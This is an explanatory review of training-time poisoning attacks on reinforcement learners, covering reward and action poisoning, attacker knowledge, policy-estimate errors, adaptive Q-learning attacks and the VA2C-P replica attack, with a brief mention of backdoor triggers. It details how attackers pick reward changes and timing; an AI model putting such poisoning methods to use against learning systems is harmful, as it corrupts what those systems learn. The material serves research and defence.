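# How an attacker's errors in estimating a reinforcement learner's policy affect training-time attacks

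## What can an attacker see and change while a reinforcement learner trains?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The training data come from the program's interactions with its environment, which often includes ordinary users, so outsiders can tamper with the data. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a seller on a shopping platform might use fake purchases and reviews to mislead the ranking algorithm. Researchers call such tampering a training-time attack, or poisoning. In many of these attacks, the attacker plans each change using an estimate of how the program behaves at that moment, and the estimate can be wrong. How much a wrong estimate weakens the attack depends on what the attacker can see and change.

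### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each step, the learner (also called the agent or the victim) is in some *state*, picks an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to the next state. Its *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *environment* is the set of rules that determine the rewards and next states. Papers usually model it as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action.

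Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use an example with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. A *discount factor* of 0.9 multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. The *value* of a policy is the average sum of discounted rewards it earns. A learner that always stays earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it moves once and then always stays, it earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. So the best policy is to stay in both states.

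An attacker can swap the recorded rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. The same calculation then gives 10 for moving and 9 for staying, so a learner trained on these records will learn to move forever, which earns nothing in the real environment. The attacker has changed four rewards by 1 each, and Ma and colleagues measure the size of the attack as the length of the vector of changes, √4 = 2.

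### The training loop

The attack on A and B is easy partly because the data sit still. All four records exist before learning starts, every combination of state and action appears among them, and the attacker can solve one optimisation problem over the whole set. Most reinforcement learners gather data as they go. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, write the process as a loop. In round *k* the learner acts with its current policy $\pi_k$ and collects a batch of states, actions and rewards, $O_k$. It then applies its *update rule* $f$ to get the next policy:

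$$\pi_{k+1} = f(\pi_k, O_k).$$

Between collection and update, the attacker sees the batch $O_k$ and replaces it with an altered batch $\check{O}_k$. The learner's update then produces $f(\pi_k, \check{O}_k)$ instead of $f(\pi_k, O_k)$. The attacker controls only the second input to the update rule $f$.

This loop makes poisoning harder in two ways. First, the attacker has to commit to a change in round *k* before the data from later rounds exist. Second, each change alters which data come next. Suppose the learner with states A and B starts every batch in A, takes ten steps, and stays with probability 0.9 at each step (these numbers are illustrative and not from a paper). The chance that a batch contains no "move" is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. In such a batch, an attacker who edits only rewards cannot inflate the reward for moving and can only make staying look worse. If earlier tampering has lowered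 the probability of staying to 0.5, that chance falls to about 0.1%, and the attacker nearly always has records of both staying and moving to edit.

Consecutive steps also depend on one another, so an attacker who looks only at immediate rewards can help the learner by mistake. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which one action gives a smaller immediate reward than the other but leads, some steps later, to a much larger one. Such an attacker would push the learner towards that action. A similar effect appeared in their experiments, where an attacker who perturbed rewards in random directions sometimes improved the learner's performance.

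In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples labelled with correct answers, an attacker can simply replace the answers with the ones it wants. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, notes that this also works against a program that learns by copying recorded actions. Most reinforcement learners instead learn what to do from rewards and consequences, so the attacker has to influence them through those.

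### What the attacker can change, and to what end

An attacker may tamper with the exchange between learner and environment at several points. Sun and colleagues illustrate three of them with a system that recommends items to users. Blocking or faking a user's click changes the *reward*. Raising a teenager's recorded age changes the *observed state*. Slipping an extra item into the list of recommendations changes the *action*. The attacker can also alter the *environment dynamics*, the rules by which actions lead to next states. In Xu's *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker does this by changing physical settings such as friction or slope. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker works indirectly, through the behaviour of a second agent that shares the environment.

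These powers differ in strength. Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker who can set rewards freely can teach the learner they study any target policy. Changing actions gives less control. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an attacker who intercepts the chosen action and passes a different one to the environment. The learner sees only the resulting reward and next state, and attributes them to the action it chose. To limit interventions, the attacks leave the learner alone when it picks the target action and make the outcome worse when it picks any other. This requires every state to have an action worse than the target action.

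Applied to A and B, this condition rules out the policy "always move", because moving is the worst action. With only two actions per state, the target action must be better than the other one in every state, so the condition allows only the optimal policy, which the learner would have found without an attack. The attacker could instead exchange the two actions at every step. The learner would learn to choose "move", but the environment would receive "stay", so the learner would still collect 1 per step while the attacker intervened every time. Liu and Lai describe this exchange attack and set it aside for those reasons.

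Each of these attackers has a limit, called the *attack budget*. Sun and colleagues cap both the number of rounds the attacker may poison and the size of the change in any one round. Liu and Lai count altered actions. Rakhsha and colleagues average the absolute change in reward over all steps and add a penalty for each step on which the learner departs from the target policy. Comparing budgets across papers therefore requires some care.

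A *targeted* attack pushes the learner towards a particular policy and succeeds if the learned policy ends up close to it. An *untargeted* attack aims only to lower the learner's total reward. Sun and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack is usually harder for an attacker who doesn't know the environment, since it must first discover what bad behaviour looks like there and then lead the learner to it. The MPI-SWS tutorial treats an untargeted attack as a targeted one in which any policy whose value falls below some threshold is an acceptable target. It also mentions the crude shortcut of flipping the sign of every reward. This works on A and B, where the learner now sees −1 for staying and 0 for moving, so it moves. The size of this change to the rewards is √8, about 2.8, while the swap described earlier has size 2 and opens the same gap of 1 between the two actions.

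### What the attacker knows

An attacker who can alter a reward may not know which alteration will help. Four kinds of knowledge are relevant to that choice, and an attacker can have any of them without the others.

- **The environment**: that staying pays 1, and that moving from A leads to B.
- **The update rule**: which algorithm turns a batch of data into the next policy, and with what settings.
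- **The policy parameters**: the numbers that fix the learner's current policy, such as the weights of its neural network. Whoever can read them can compute that the learner now stays in A with probability 0.9.
- **The observed states and actions**: the running record of what the learner did and where. It contains samples from the policy, and a run of nine stays and one move is compatible with 0.9 but also with 0.8.

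Papers summarise all this as "white-box" or "black-box", but they use the terms differently. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a white-box attacker knows the learning algorithm and the policy's weights and architecture. Liu and Lai call an attacker white-box if it knows the environment, the algorithm, the learner's earlier policies, or all of these, and the white-box attack they analyse uses only the environment. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) use "black-box" to mean that the attacker doesn't know the environment's dynamics. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which concerns learners trained on many tasks so that they adapt quickly to new ones, calls its attack black-box although the attacker has access to the policy model.

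| "Black-box" setting | Environment | Update rule | Policy parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | unknown | known | unknown |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Liu and Lai | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Xu, black-box [A] | known | unknown | known |
| Xu, black-box [B] | known | unknown | unknown |
| Xu, double-black-box | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* | unknown | unknown | known |

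Even an attacker with "unknown" in every column can observe the learner. The attackers studied by Rakhsha and colleagues and by Liu and Lai see every state, action and reward, and the guarantees for their attacks assume an efficient learner, meaning one whose mistakes become rarer as training goes on. Xu's double-black-box attacker also watches the learner's behaviour.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" can mislead readers about whether an attacker uses the learner's policy. The attacker in Xu's setting [A] is called "black-box" but reads the policy, while the one in Liu and Lai's white-box analysis never looks at it. To judge the effect of errors about the policy, it is more useful to call an attacker white-box if it can read the policy and black-box if it can't. A black-box attacker in this sense may still know the update rule, as the one in Sun and colleagues' black-box setting does.

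### Measuring the error in a policy estimate

A black-box attacker that wants to reason about the current policy needs a working model of it, the *policy estimate*. The *estimation error* is the distance between this estimate and the true current policy. A convenient measure is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions *p* and *q*:

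$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

The total variation distance between two action distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when no action has positive probability under both. If the learner in state A stays with probability 0.9 and moves with probability 0.1, but the attacker estimates 0.6 and 0.4, each probability differs by 0.3. The distance is half the sum of these differences, which is 0.3.

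For any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the action, such as the immediate reward in A, the average under the attacker's estimate differs from the true average by at most the total variation distance. Here the true average reward is 0.9 and the attacker would predict 0.6, so the error of 0.3 equals the bound.

Full probabilities matter because many learners choose actions at random. An attacker who knows only that "stay" is the more likely action in A can't tell a learner that stays with probability 0.51 from one that stays with probability 0.99, though the two policies are 0.48 apart. Sun and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried an older targeted attack on learners with random policies. The attack altered states until the target action became the most likely, but a learner that takes an action with probability 0.51 still does something else 49% of the time, and the attack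 failed in most cases.

A policy covers many states, so comparing whole policies requires combining the distances in single states. One can take the largest distance, as Sun and colleagues do, or average the distances, weighting each state by how often the learner visits it. These two measures can give very different errors. If the attacker's estimate is off by 0.3 in state A and exact in state B, and the learner spends a tenth of its time in A and the rest in B, the largest error is 0.3 and the average error is 0.03.

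### Training time and test time

Much of the earlier work on attacking reinforcement learners is about attacks made after training, when the policy no longer changes. Ma and colleagues give the example of a program that plays the video game Pong. A *test-time* attacker alters a few pixels so that the program moves its paddle down where it would have moved up, but the policy stays the same. Rakhsha and colleagues note that the harm from such an attack ends when the interference ends. The effects of poisoning outlast the attack because poisoning changes what the learner has learned, but it requires access during training, which an attacker won't always have. In a backdoor attack, which the MPI-SWS tutorial covers, the attacker combines both kinds of attack by using poisoning to plant a harmful response to a rare trigger, then setting off that response after deployment.

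A policy is considerably harder to estimate while the learner is still training. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019), the attacker doesn't know how the target was trained and can't use its training environment, but the target has stopped learning and exploring. Every observation therefore gives information about the same policy, and more observations can only help. During training, each update moves the policy away from the one that produced the attacker's data. For example, an attacker might correctly estimate the probability of staying in A as 0.9. If the next update lowers that probability to 0.7, the estimate is off by 0.2. The part of the estimation error caused by such updates is called *staleness*.

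The boundary between the two situations is not always clear. Xu points to lifelong reinforcement learning, in which a learner faces one task after another and alternates between learning and performing for as long as it runs. An attacker who arrives after such a learner is deployed may still be attacking a policy that is changing.

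## Why would an attacker need to know the learner's current policy?

The poisoned update $\pi_{k+1} = f(\pi_k, \check{O}_k)$ depends on both the data $\check{O}_k$, which the attacker chooses, and the learner's current policy $\pi_k$. The same altered reward can change one learner's behaviour a lot and another's hardly at all. To predict the effect of a change, the attacker therefore needs some idea of the current policy.

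### Five uses of a policy estimate

The attack that Sun and colleagues designed uses a policy estimate in five ways, and a single round of it shows them all.

The attacker first predicts the learner's next policy with and without an attack. It does this by applying the learner's update rule to its estimate of the current policy, once with the clean batch of data and once with a candidate altered batch. A white-box attacker copies the true policy into its estimate at the start of every round, so both predictions start from the correct policy. A black-box attacker has to carry its own estimate forward from the previous round.

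If the attack is untargeted, the attacker must next estimate how much reward the predicted policy would collect. The learner hasn't acted with that policy yet, so all the data come from the old one. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each recorded action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy would move with probability 0.2 and the old one moved with probability 0.1, each recorded move counts double. An attacker who thinks the old probability was 0.4 would count each move as half, so an error in estimating the old policy directly distorts the reward estimate. To make the reward estimate less noisy, the attacker also trains a *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward the current policy will collect from each state.

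The attacker uses these predictions to search, within the limit on perturbation size, for the altered batch whose predicted next policy best serves the attacker's goal. The search adjusts the data in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the predicted outcome. If the policy estimate is wrong, that direction can be wrong too.

An attacker with a limited budget must also choose which updates to attack. Sun and colleagues define the *stability radius* of an update as the smallest change to the data that would move the next policy by more than a chosen amount, so an update with a small radius is vulnerable. Their attacker measures the distance between its two predicted policies and attacks when that distance ranks high among those it has seen so far. For example, if it may poison 30 of 100 rounds and has poisoned 12 of the first 40, it has 18 attacks left for 60 rounds, so it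 attacks when the distance is in the top 30%. In experiments with white-box attackers, this rule almost always lowered the learner's reward more than choosing rounds at random did.

Finally, a targeted attacker needs to know how far the learner's policy is from the target policy. An attacker who underestimates this distance may stop too early, and one who overestimates it uses some of the attack budget on a learner that already behaves as intended.

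Some of these needs remain after training ends. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that finding the best attack on a learner with a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process, whose rules include the learner's action probabilities. An attacker who knows these probabilities and the environment can compute the best attack, and one who knows neither can still learn an attack by trial and error because the rules stay the same while it practises. During training, the learner's policy changes, so an attack that worked in one round may fail in a later one.

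### How the same reward change can have different effects

*Policy-gradient* learners show how strongly the effect of an attack can depend on the policy. These learners make an action more likely when it earns more reward than expected, and less likely when it earns less. Many of them use a *softmax* policy, which stores a number $z_a$, called a logit, for each action and converts the logits into probabilities:

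$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, give the standard update for one sampled action. If the learner takes action $a$ and receives reward $R$, the logit of $a$ moves by $\eta(R-b)(1-p(a))$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $b$ is the learner's estimate of its average reward. Every other logit moves the opposite way, in proportion to that action's probability. So if an attacker changes the reward by $D$ and $b$ stays the same, the logit of the sampled action moves by an extra

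$$\eta \, D \, (1-p(a)).$$

The following examples apply this formula to invented numbers. Suppose the learner in state A stays with probability 0.95, but the attacker believes the probability is 0.5. The attacker then calculates the factor $1-p(a)$ as 0.5 instead of 0.05, so it expects ten times the real effect on the logit.

The difference in behaviour is even larger. Suppose the step size is 0.5, the attacker lowers the reward for staying by 1, and the learner would otherwise have received exactly its average reward. The attacker expects the probability of staying to fall from 0.5 to about 0.38, but it falls from 0.95 to about 0.948. The expected drop is about fifty times the real one, because the logits move less than the attacker expects and because the same change in logits has less effect on a probability close to 1.

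Estimation errors of the same size can therefore have very different consequences. If the true probability is 0.6 and the attacker believes 0.5, it overestimates the effect on the logit by a quarter. If the true probability is 0.99 and the attacker believes 0.89, which is also an error of 0.1, it overestimates the effect elevenfold.

An attacker could instead raise the reward for moving, which the learner does with probability 0.05. Each change then moves the logit by 0.95 times the step size times $D$, or 19 times as much as the same change to the reward for staying. But a batch of ten steps contains a move only about 40% of the time. With two actions, the larger effect and the lower frequency cancel exactly, so the average effect per step is the same whether the attacker penalises staying or rewards moving. However, penalising staying requires an edit on 95% of steps, while rewarding moving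 requires one on 5%. An attacker with a limited number of edits should therefore wait for the rare action, and it needs a policy estimate to know which action is rare and how long it may have to wait.

How often the learner visits a state also matters. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the average update for a whole environment, which is proportional to both the probability of the action and the frequency of visits to the state. That frequency depends on the learner's policy in other states too, so an attacker with a perfect estimate of the policy in state A could still misjudge the effect of a change there.

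With three or more actions, a wrong estimate can make an attack backfire. Suppose the learner chooses actions *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the attacker wants it to choose *c*. When the learner takes *b*, the attacker lowers its reward by 1. With a step size of 1, this lowers the logit of *b* by 0.7 and raises the logit of *a* by 0.6 but that of *c* by only 0.1, so the probability of *c* falls from 0.10 to about 0.08. If the probabilities of *a* and *b* were swapped, the same reward change would raise the probability of *c* to about 0.12. An attacker who mixed up *a* and *b* would therefore make *c* less likely while expecting to make it more likely. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) derives the general rule behind this effect, that the total size of the update depends on the probabilities of all the actions and not just the sampled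 one.

How much the attacker needs to know depends partly on the update rule. The standard update barely changes a policy that has become too confident in a bad action. To help such learners, Garg and colleagues proposed an update that moves only the logit of the sampled action and leaves out the factor $1-p(a)$. Against this update, an attacker who believes $p(a)$ is 0.5 when it is 0.95 would predict the movement of the logit correctly. For small changes, the attacker would still overestimate the effect on $p(a)$ about fivefold.

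### Planning with the learner's internal state

An attacker may need to plan more than one update ahead, because a change now also affects what the learner does next. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) treat poisoning as a control problem in which the attacker repeatedly observes a state, makes a change and incurs a loss. The state includes the learner's current model, which the attacker knows exactly. They prove that if the attacker misjudges the distribution of future data, its loss grows at most in proportion to the error. They give no such bound for an attacker who misjudges the learner's model.

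Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same approach to *Q-learning*. A Q-learner keeps a table $Q$ with an entry for each state and action, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it takes the action with the highest entry, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. If the attacker adds $\delta_t$ to the reward $r_t$, the learner calculates a new estimate for the action it has just taken:

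$$y_t = (r_t+\delta_t) + \gamma\max_{b}Q_t(s_{t+1},b).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. The learner then moves the table entry for that action a fraction $\alpha_t$ (the step size) of the way towards $y_t$. The attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and it sees the current state, action, reward and next state, as well as the whole table $Q_t$. It may change each reward by at most $\Delta$, and its cost is the expected number of steps on which the learner's table does not produce the target policy. An attack is *feasible* if this cost is finite.

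Zhang and colleagues call an attack *adaptive* if $\delta_t$ depends on $Q_t$, and *non-adaptive* if $\delta_t$ depends only on the current state, action and next state. Other papers use the word more loosely. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), an attacker is adaptive if it uses the learner's past interactions, even without access to the learner's internals.

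### How large must the reward changes be?

The first results concern the size limit $\Delta$. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and that its step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Every entry of the table then eventually stays within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of its correct value, whatever the attacker does. If $\Delta$ is too small to close the gap between the best action and the target action, the attack must fail.

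Their running example is a row of five cells with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move costs 0.1 and reaching the goal pays 1, so the best policy is to go right everywhere. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost cell. The example has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Value in the example | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | 0.0069 | Below it, the learner eventually learns the optimal policy |
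| $\Delta_2$ | 0.0069 | Below it, the attacker cannot maintain the target policy |
| $\Delta_3$ | 0.132 | Above it, a non-adaptive attack is feasible |
| $\Delta_4$ | 1 (found by simulation) | Above it, the size limit never restricts the fast adaptive attack |

The first three follow from the gap in value between the best action and the target action. In the leftmost cell, this gap is about 0.139. With a discount factor of 0.9, $\Delta_2$ is $(1-0.9)/2$ times the gap and $\Delta_3$ is $(1+0.9)/2$ times the gap.

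These thresholds can be far from the point at which attacks start to work. In the earlier example with states A and B, the gap between staying and moving is 1, so the formulas give $\Delta_2 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_3 = 0.95$ for the target policy "always move". But a non-adaptive attack works in this example whenever $\Delta$ is above 0.5, because the attacker can then give moving a higher reward than staying. Zhang and colleagues also saw attacks succeed in their experiments below the thresholds that guarantee success.

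### How much faster is an attacker who can see the Q-table?

The non-adaptive attack changes the rewards so that the target policy becomes optimal, but the learner must try the relevant actions to discover this, which can take a long time. In the row of cells, a learner that follows the target policy starts next to the goal and goes left only when it explores at random. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, it goes left on 5% of steps. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that each extra cell multiplies the expected time to reach the leftmost cell by about 19.

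The *fast adaptive attack* instead leads the learner to the target states. It begins with the one farthest from the starting point, uses rewards to guide the learner there, and teaches it the target action. It then moves on to the next target state while preserving what the learner has already been taught.

At each step, the attacker reads the table and calculates the reward change needed to make the desired action's entry slightly higher than the others. Suppose that in state A the entry for staying is 10, the entry for moving is 9 and the step size is 0.5. The learner tries moving. Without an attack, the entry for moving would remain 9. To raise it to 10.1, the attacker must add 1.1/0.5 = 2.2 to the reward. With a step size of 0.1, it would have to add 11. So if the learner's step size shrinks over time, the attacker needs larger reward changes later in training to change an entry by the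 same amount.

For an environment divided into episodes of at most $H$ steps, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected cost of this attack is at most

$$\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\left[\,kH|S| + D_\varepsilon\left(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}\,\right].$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $k$ is the number of target states. $D_\varepsilon$ measures how long it takes to get between the two states that are farthest apart, allowing for the learner's random exploration. The bound holds only if $\Delta$ is large enough that the attacker can always make the change it wants.

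In grid worlds, where the learner moves between neighbouring cells, the cost grows only polynomially with the number of states if episode length grows no faster than the number of states and $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. The limit on $k$ matters because, with two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each additional target state multiplies the second term in the brackets by 20.

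For the non-adaptive attack, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound that can grow exponentially with the number of states. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that non-adaptive attacks require exponential time. The proof does not establish this in general, because an upper bound only limits how slow an attack can be, and the row of cells is a single example in which exploration is slow. A better-designed non-adaptive attack might be faster in other environments.

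### What the experiments found

In the five-cell example, the non-adaptive attack from the proof had an average cost of 9,430 steps in runs of 100,000 steps, while the fast adaptive attack had a cost of 30.4. But the adaptive attacker could also change each reward by up to 1, rather than 0.2, so its knowledge of the table doesn't explain the whole difference.

A fairer comparison gives both attackers the same limit. Zhang and colleagues used TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to search for better attacks of both types. With a limit of 1, the best adaptive attack made the learner adopt the target policy in about 13 steps, and non-adaptive attacks were still much slower. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones. Seeing the table seems to help little if the attacker can't make changes large enough to exploit it.

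As the number of cells increased from 3 to 12, with a limit of 2 for every attack, the cost of the best non-adaptive attack found grew roughly exponentially, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. This is the strongest evidence for the separation, although it covers one family of very small environments. The experiments also used a constant step size of 0.9, which violates the step-size conditions behind the first three thresholds.

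Access to the table was not enough by itself. When TD3 had to find an adaptive attack from scratch, the learner learned all the target actions in none of four experiments. TD3 did much better when it started from the fast adaptive attack, probably because that attack could already lead the learner to the target states. In one ten-by-ten grid, the combination took about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the fast adaptive attack alone.

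Zhang and colleagues also attacked a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. The learner had already mastered balancing a pole on a cart, and the attack made its performance fall much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers froze all but the last layer of the network, so the attacker had far fewer numbers to track than if the whole network were training.

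### Exact knowledge and approximate knowledge

According to the tutorial from MPI-SWS, the faster attack requires a white-box attacker and may be easier to detect because its rewards keep changing from the learner's point of view. The attacker also needs a map of the environment to plan the learner's route. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists five papers, published between 2021 and 2025, in which the attacker has to learn about the environment through interaction instead.

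The theory compares an attacker who knows the Q-table exactly with one who ignores it. It does not cover an attacker who knows the table approximately, so we can't infer from it whether a small error would add a few steps to the attack or remove most of the advantage of knowing the table. Some adaptive attacks use much less information. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) studies an attack on a learner that controls a wireless network. The attacker flips or shrinks the reward whenever an estimate of the learner's performance passes a threshold. The polynomial bound does not apply to this attack.

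Even a perfect policy estimate would not be enough to carry out the fast adaptive attack. In state A, the entries for staying and moving are 10 and 9. If the attacker believes that the entry for staying is 9.5, it still correctly predicts that the learner prefers to stay, so its policy estimate has no error. But it adds only 1.2 to the reward for moving, which raises that entry to 9.6, and the learner still prefers to stay. A larger safety margin would have made up for the mistake but required a larger change to the reward.

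## How well does training a replica of the learner work?

An attacker who can't read the learner's policy but knows its update rule can train a *replica*, a second learner fed the same data, and use the replica's policy as the estimate. Sun and colleagues built a replica into their attack, VA2C-P (Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison). A few years earlier, Behzadan and Munir had used one against a program learning to play Pong (*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, 2017). Both attacks did damage, but neither paper reports how far the replica's policy was from the learner's.

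### How VA2C-P chooses a change

VA2C-P starts from a two-level problem. The learner picks the policy that does best on the data it receives, and the attacker picks the data so that this choice serves the attacker. Each policy also generates the next batch of data, so the attacker should ideally solve the problem for all remaining rounds at once. Sun and colleagues point out that if the attacker may poison only a small share of the rounds, this full problem is NP-hard (roughly, no known method solves every case in reasonable time), even for an attacker who knows the environment completely.

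VA2C-P therefore plans one round ahead:

$$\min_{\check{O}_k} \; L_A(\check{\pi}_{k+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \check{\pi}_{k+1} = f(\check{\pi}_k, \check{O}_k), \quad U(O_k, \check{O}_k) \le u.$$

Here $L_A$ is the attacker's loss, which is the learner's expected reward in an untargeted attack and the distance to the target policy in a targeted one. $U$ measures the size of the attacker's change, and $u$ is the limit on that size. For rewards, $U$ is the root-mean-square change, so with $u = 0.1$ and a batch of 100 steps, the attacker may change every reward by 0.1 or a single reward by 1.

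The one-round plan always satisfies the constraints of the full problem, but it may not be the best plan, because a change that hurts the learner badly in the next round could still leave it in a good position to recover. Sun and colleagues show that, for deterministic environments and policies, the one-round plan can be optimal only if the direction of change that most harms the next policy aligns with the direction that most harms later ones. The attacker can check this only after seeing the later data.

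To search for the best altered rewards, the attacker needs to know how changing each reward affects the predicted outcome. A formula gives this for the simplest policy-gradient learner. For PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used and more complicated algorithm, the attacker takes each reward in turn, raises it slightly, runs a trial update on its model of the learner, and notes how the prediction changes. With a batch of 1,000 steps, the attack as published needs about 1,000 trial updates for one step of the search, while the learner makes one real update.

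To predict the next policy's reward, an untargeted attacker can't rely on any critic the learner has, because that critic learned from altered rewards. The attacker sees each batch before altering it, so it fits its own critic to the true rewards. It then averages the following quantity over the batch:

$$\frac{\check{\pi}'(a|s)}{\tilde{\pi}(a|s)}\,\bigl(G - V(s)\bigr).$$

$G$ is the discounted reward that the learner later collected, $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction for state $s$, $\tilde{\pi}$ is the attacker's estimate of the current policy, and $\check{\pi}'$ is the predicted next policy.

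Errors in the replica affect this calculation through the fraction. Suppose the learner stays in state A with probability 0.8, and a batch contains eight stays, each followed by a total of 10, and two moves, each followed by a total of 9. The critic correctly predicts 9.8. If a candidate change would lower the probability of staying to 0.4, each stay gets a weight of 0.5 and each move a weight of 3. The average is −0.4, which matches the real fall from 9.8 to 9.4. Suppose instead that the replica gives a probability of 0.6 now and 0.2 after the change. The weights become 1/3 and 2, and the average is about −0.27. The attacker underestimates the damage by a third, even though its critic is exact.

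### The stability radius and the choice of rounds

The stability radius of an update, the smallest change to the data that moves the next policy by more than $\delta$, is formally

$$\phi_\delta(f, \pi, O) = \inf \{\, U(O, \check{O}) : d^{\max}[f(\pi, O), f(\pi, \check{O})] > \delta \,\},$$

where $d^{\max}$ is the largest distance between the two policies in any state. The radius depends on the update rule, the current policy and the batch.

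Under the softmax update from the previous section, the reward change an attacker needs depends heavily on the policy and the batch. In one example, the step size is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the batch has one recorded action whose true reward equals the learner's average. If the learner stays with probability 0.5 and the recorded action is to stay, the attacker must change the reward by about 0.8 to reach the threshold. If the learner stays with probability 0.95, the attacker must change the reward for the same action by about 24, but a change of about 1.3 is enough if the recorded action is to move.

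VA2C-P uses the distance between its two predicted policies instead of computing the radius. If a change within the limit $u$ makes that distance greater than $\delta$, the radius can't be larger than $u$. The definition uses the largest distance across all states, but the detailed algorithm averages the distance over the states in the batch, which is easier to compute when there are too many states to check.

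The timing rule ranks this distance against those from earlier rounds and sets the threshold for attacking based on how many attacks and rounds remain. An attacker that has been too selective therefore becomes less selective as training nears its end. For example, if it has ten attacks left for ten rounds, it attacks in every round.

Because the rule uses only the ranking, a replica that overstates every distance by the same factor would still pick the right rounds. Errors that vary from round to round are more harmful. In the softmax example, a recorded stay looks like a good opportunity if the replica is at 0.5, but the real learner at 0.95 would hardly respond.

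### What Proposition 2 bounds

Sun and colleagues support the timing rule with a bound on lost reward. If an update has a certain stability radius, measured with total variation distance, then any change smaller than the radius lowers the learner's expected total discounted reward by at most

$$\frac{4\delta^2 \gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2} + 2\delta \sum_s g(s) \max_a |A(s,a)|.$$

The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the gain or loss from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the clean next policy. $M$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $g(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$, with later visits discounted.

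In the example with states A and B, suppose the clean update would produce a learner that always stays. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner earns a total of 10, $M$ is 1, and the discounted visits add up to 10. For $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 3.6 + 2 = 5.6. If the poisoned learner stays with probability 0.9, its actual loss is 1. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the learner's total is 100 and the bound is 416, so the bound gives no useful guarantee unless $\delta$ is much smaller.

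The proposition also doesn't address estimation error. It compares two possible next policies of the real learner, both starting from the learner's true current policy, whereas the replica's error is the distance between the replica and the learner before either updates. The inequality used in the proof comes from earlier work on policy optimisation and applies to any pair of policies, so it could in principle also bound the error in the attacker's reward prediction. That would require knowing how far apart the replica and the learner are, which Sun and colleagues neither bound nor measure.

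### Copying the policy or imitating it

The white-box attacker copies the learner's parameters in every round, which resets its error to zero. The black-box attacker starts with its own policy network and applies the learner's update rule to the same data the learner receives. Sun and colleagues argue that an attack that works on this imitation will probably also work on the learner, citing Behzadan and Munir as evidence.

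The published pseudocode for the attack probably contains a mistake. It updates the replica with whichever batch, clean or poisoned, the attacker did not send to the learner, but according to the accompanying text, the replica learns from the same data as the learner. Implementing the pseudocode as written would push the replica away from the learner in every round.

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on four policy-gradient algorithms: vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO. The learners trained in five simulated environments, which were CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), and the walking and running robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. They averaged the results over ten random seeds. The policies were small neural networks with two layers of 64 units. Each learner made about a thousand updates, so a replica would have had to track the learner's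 policy for that long.

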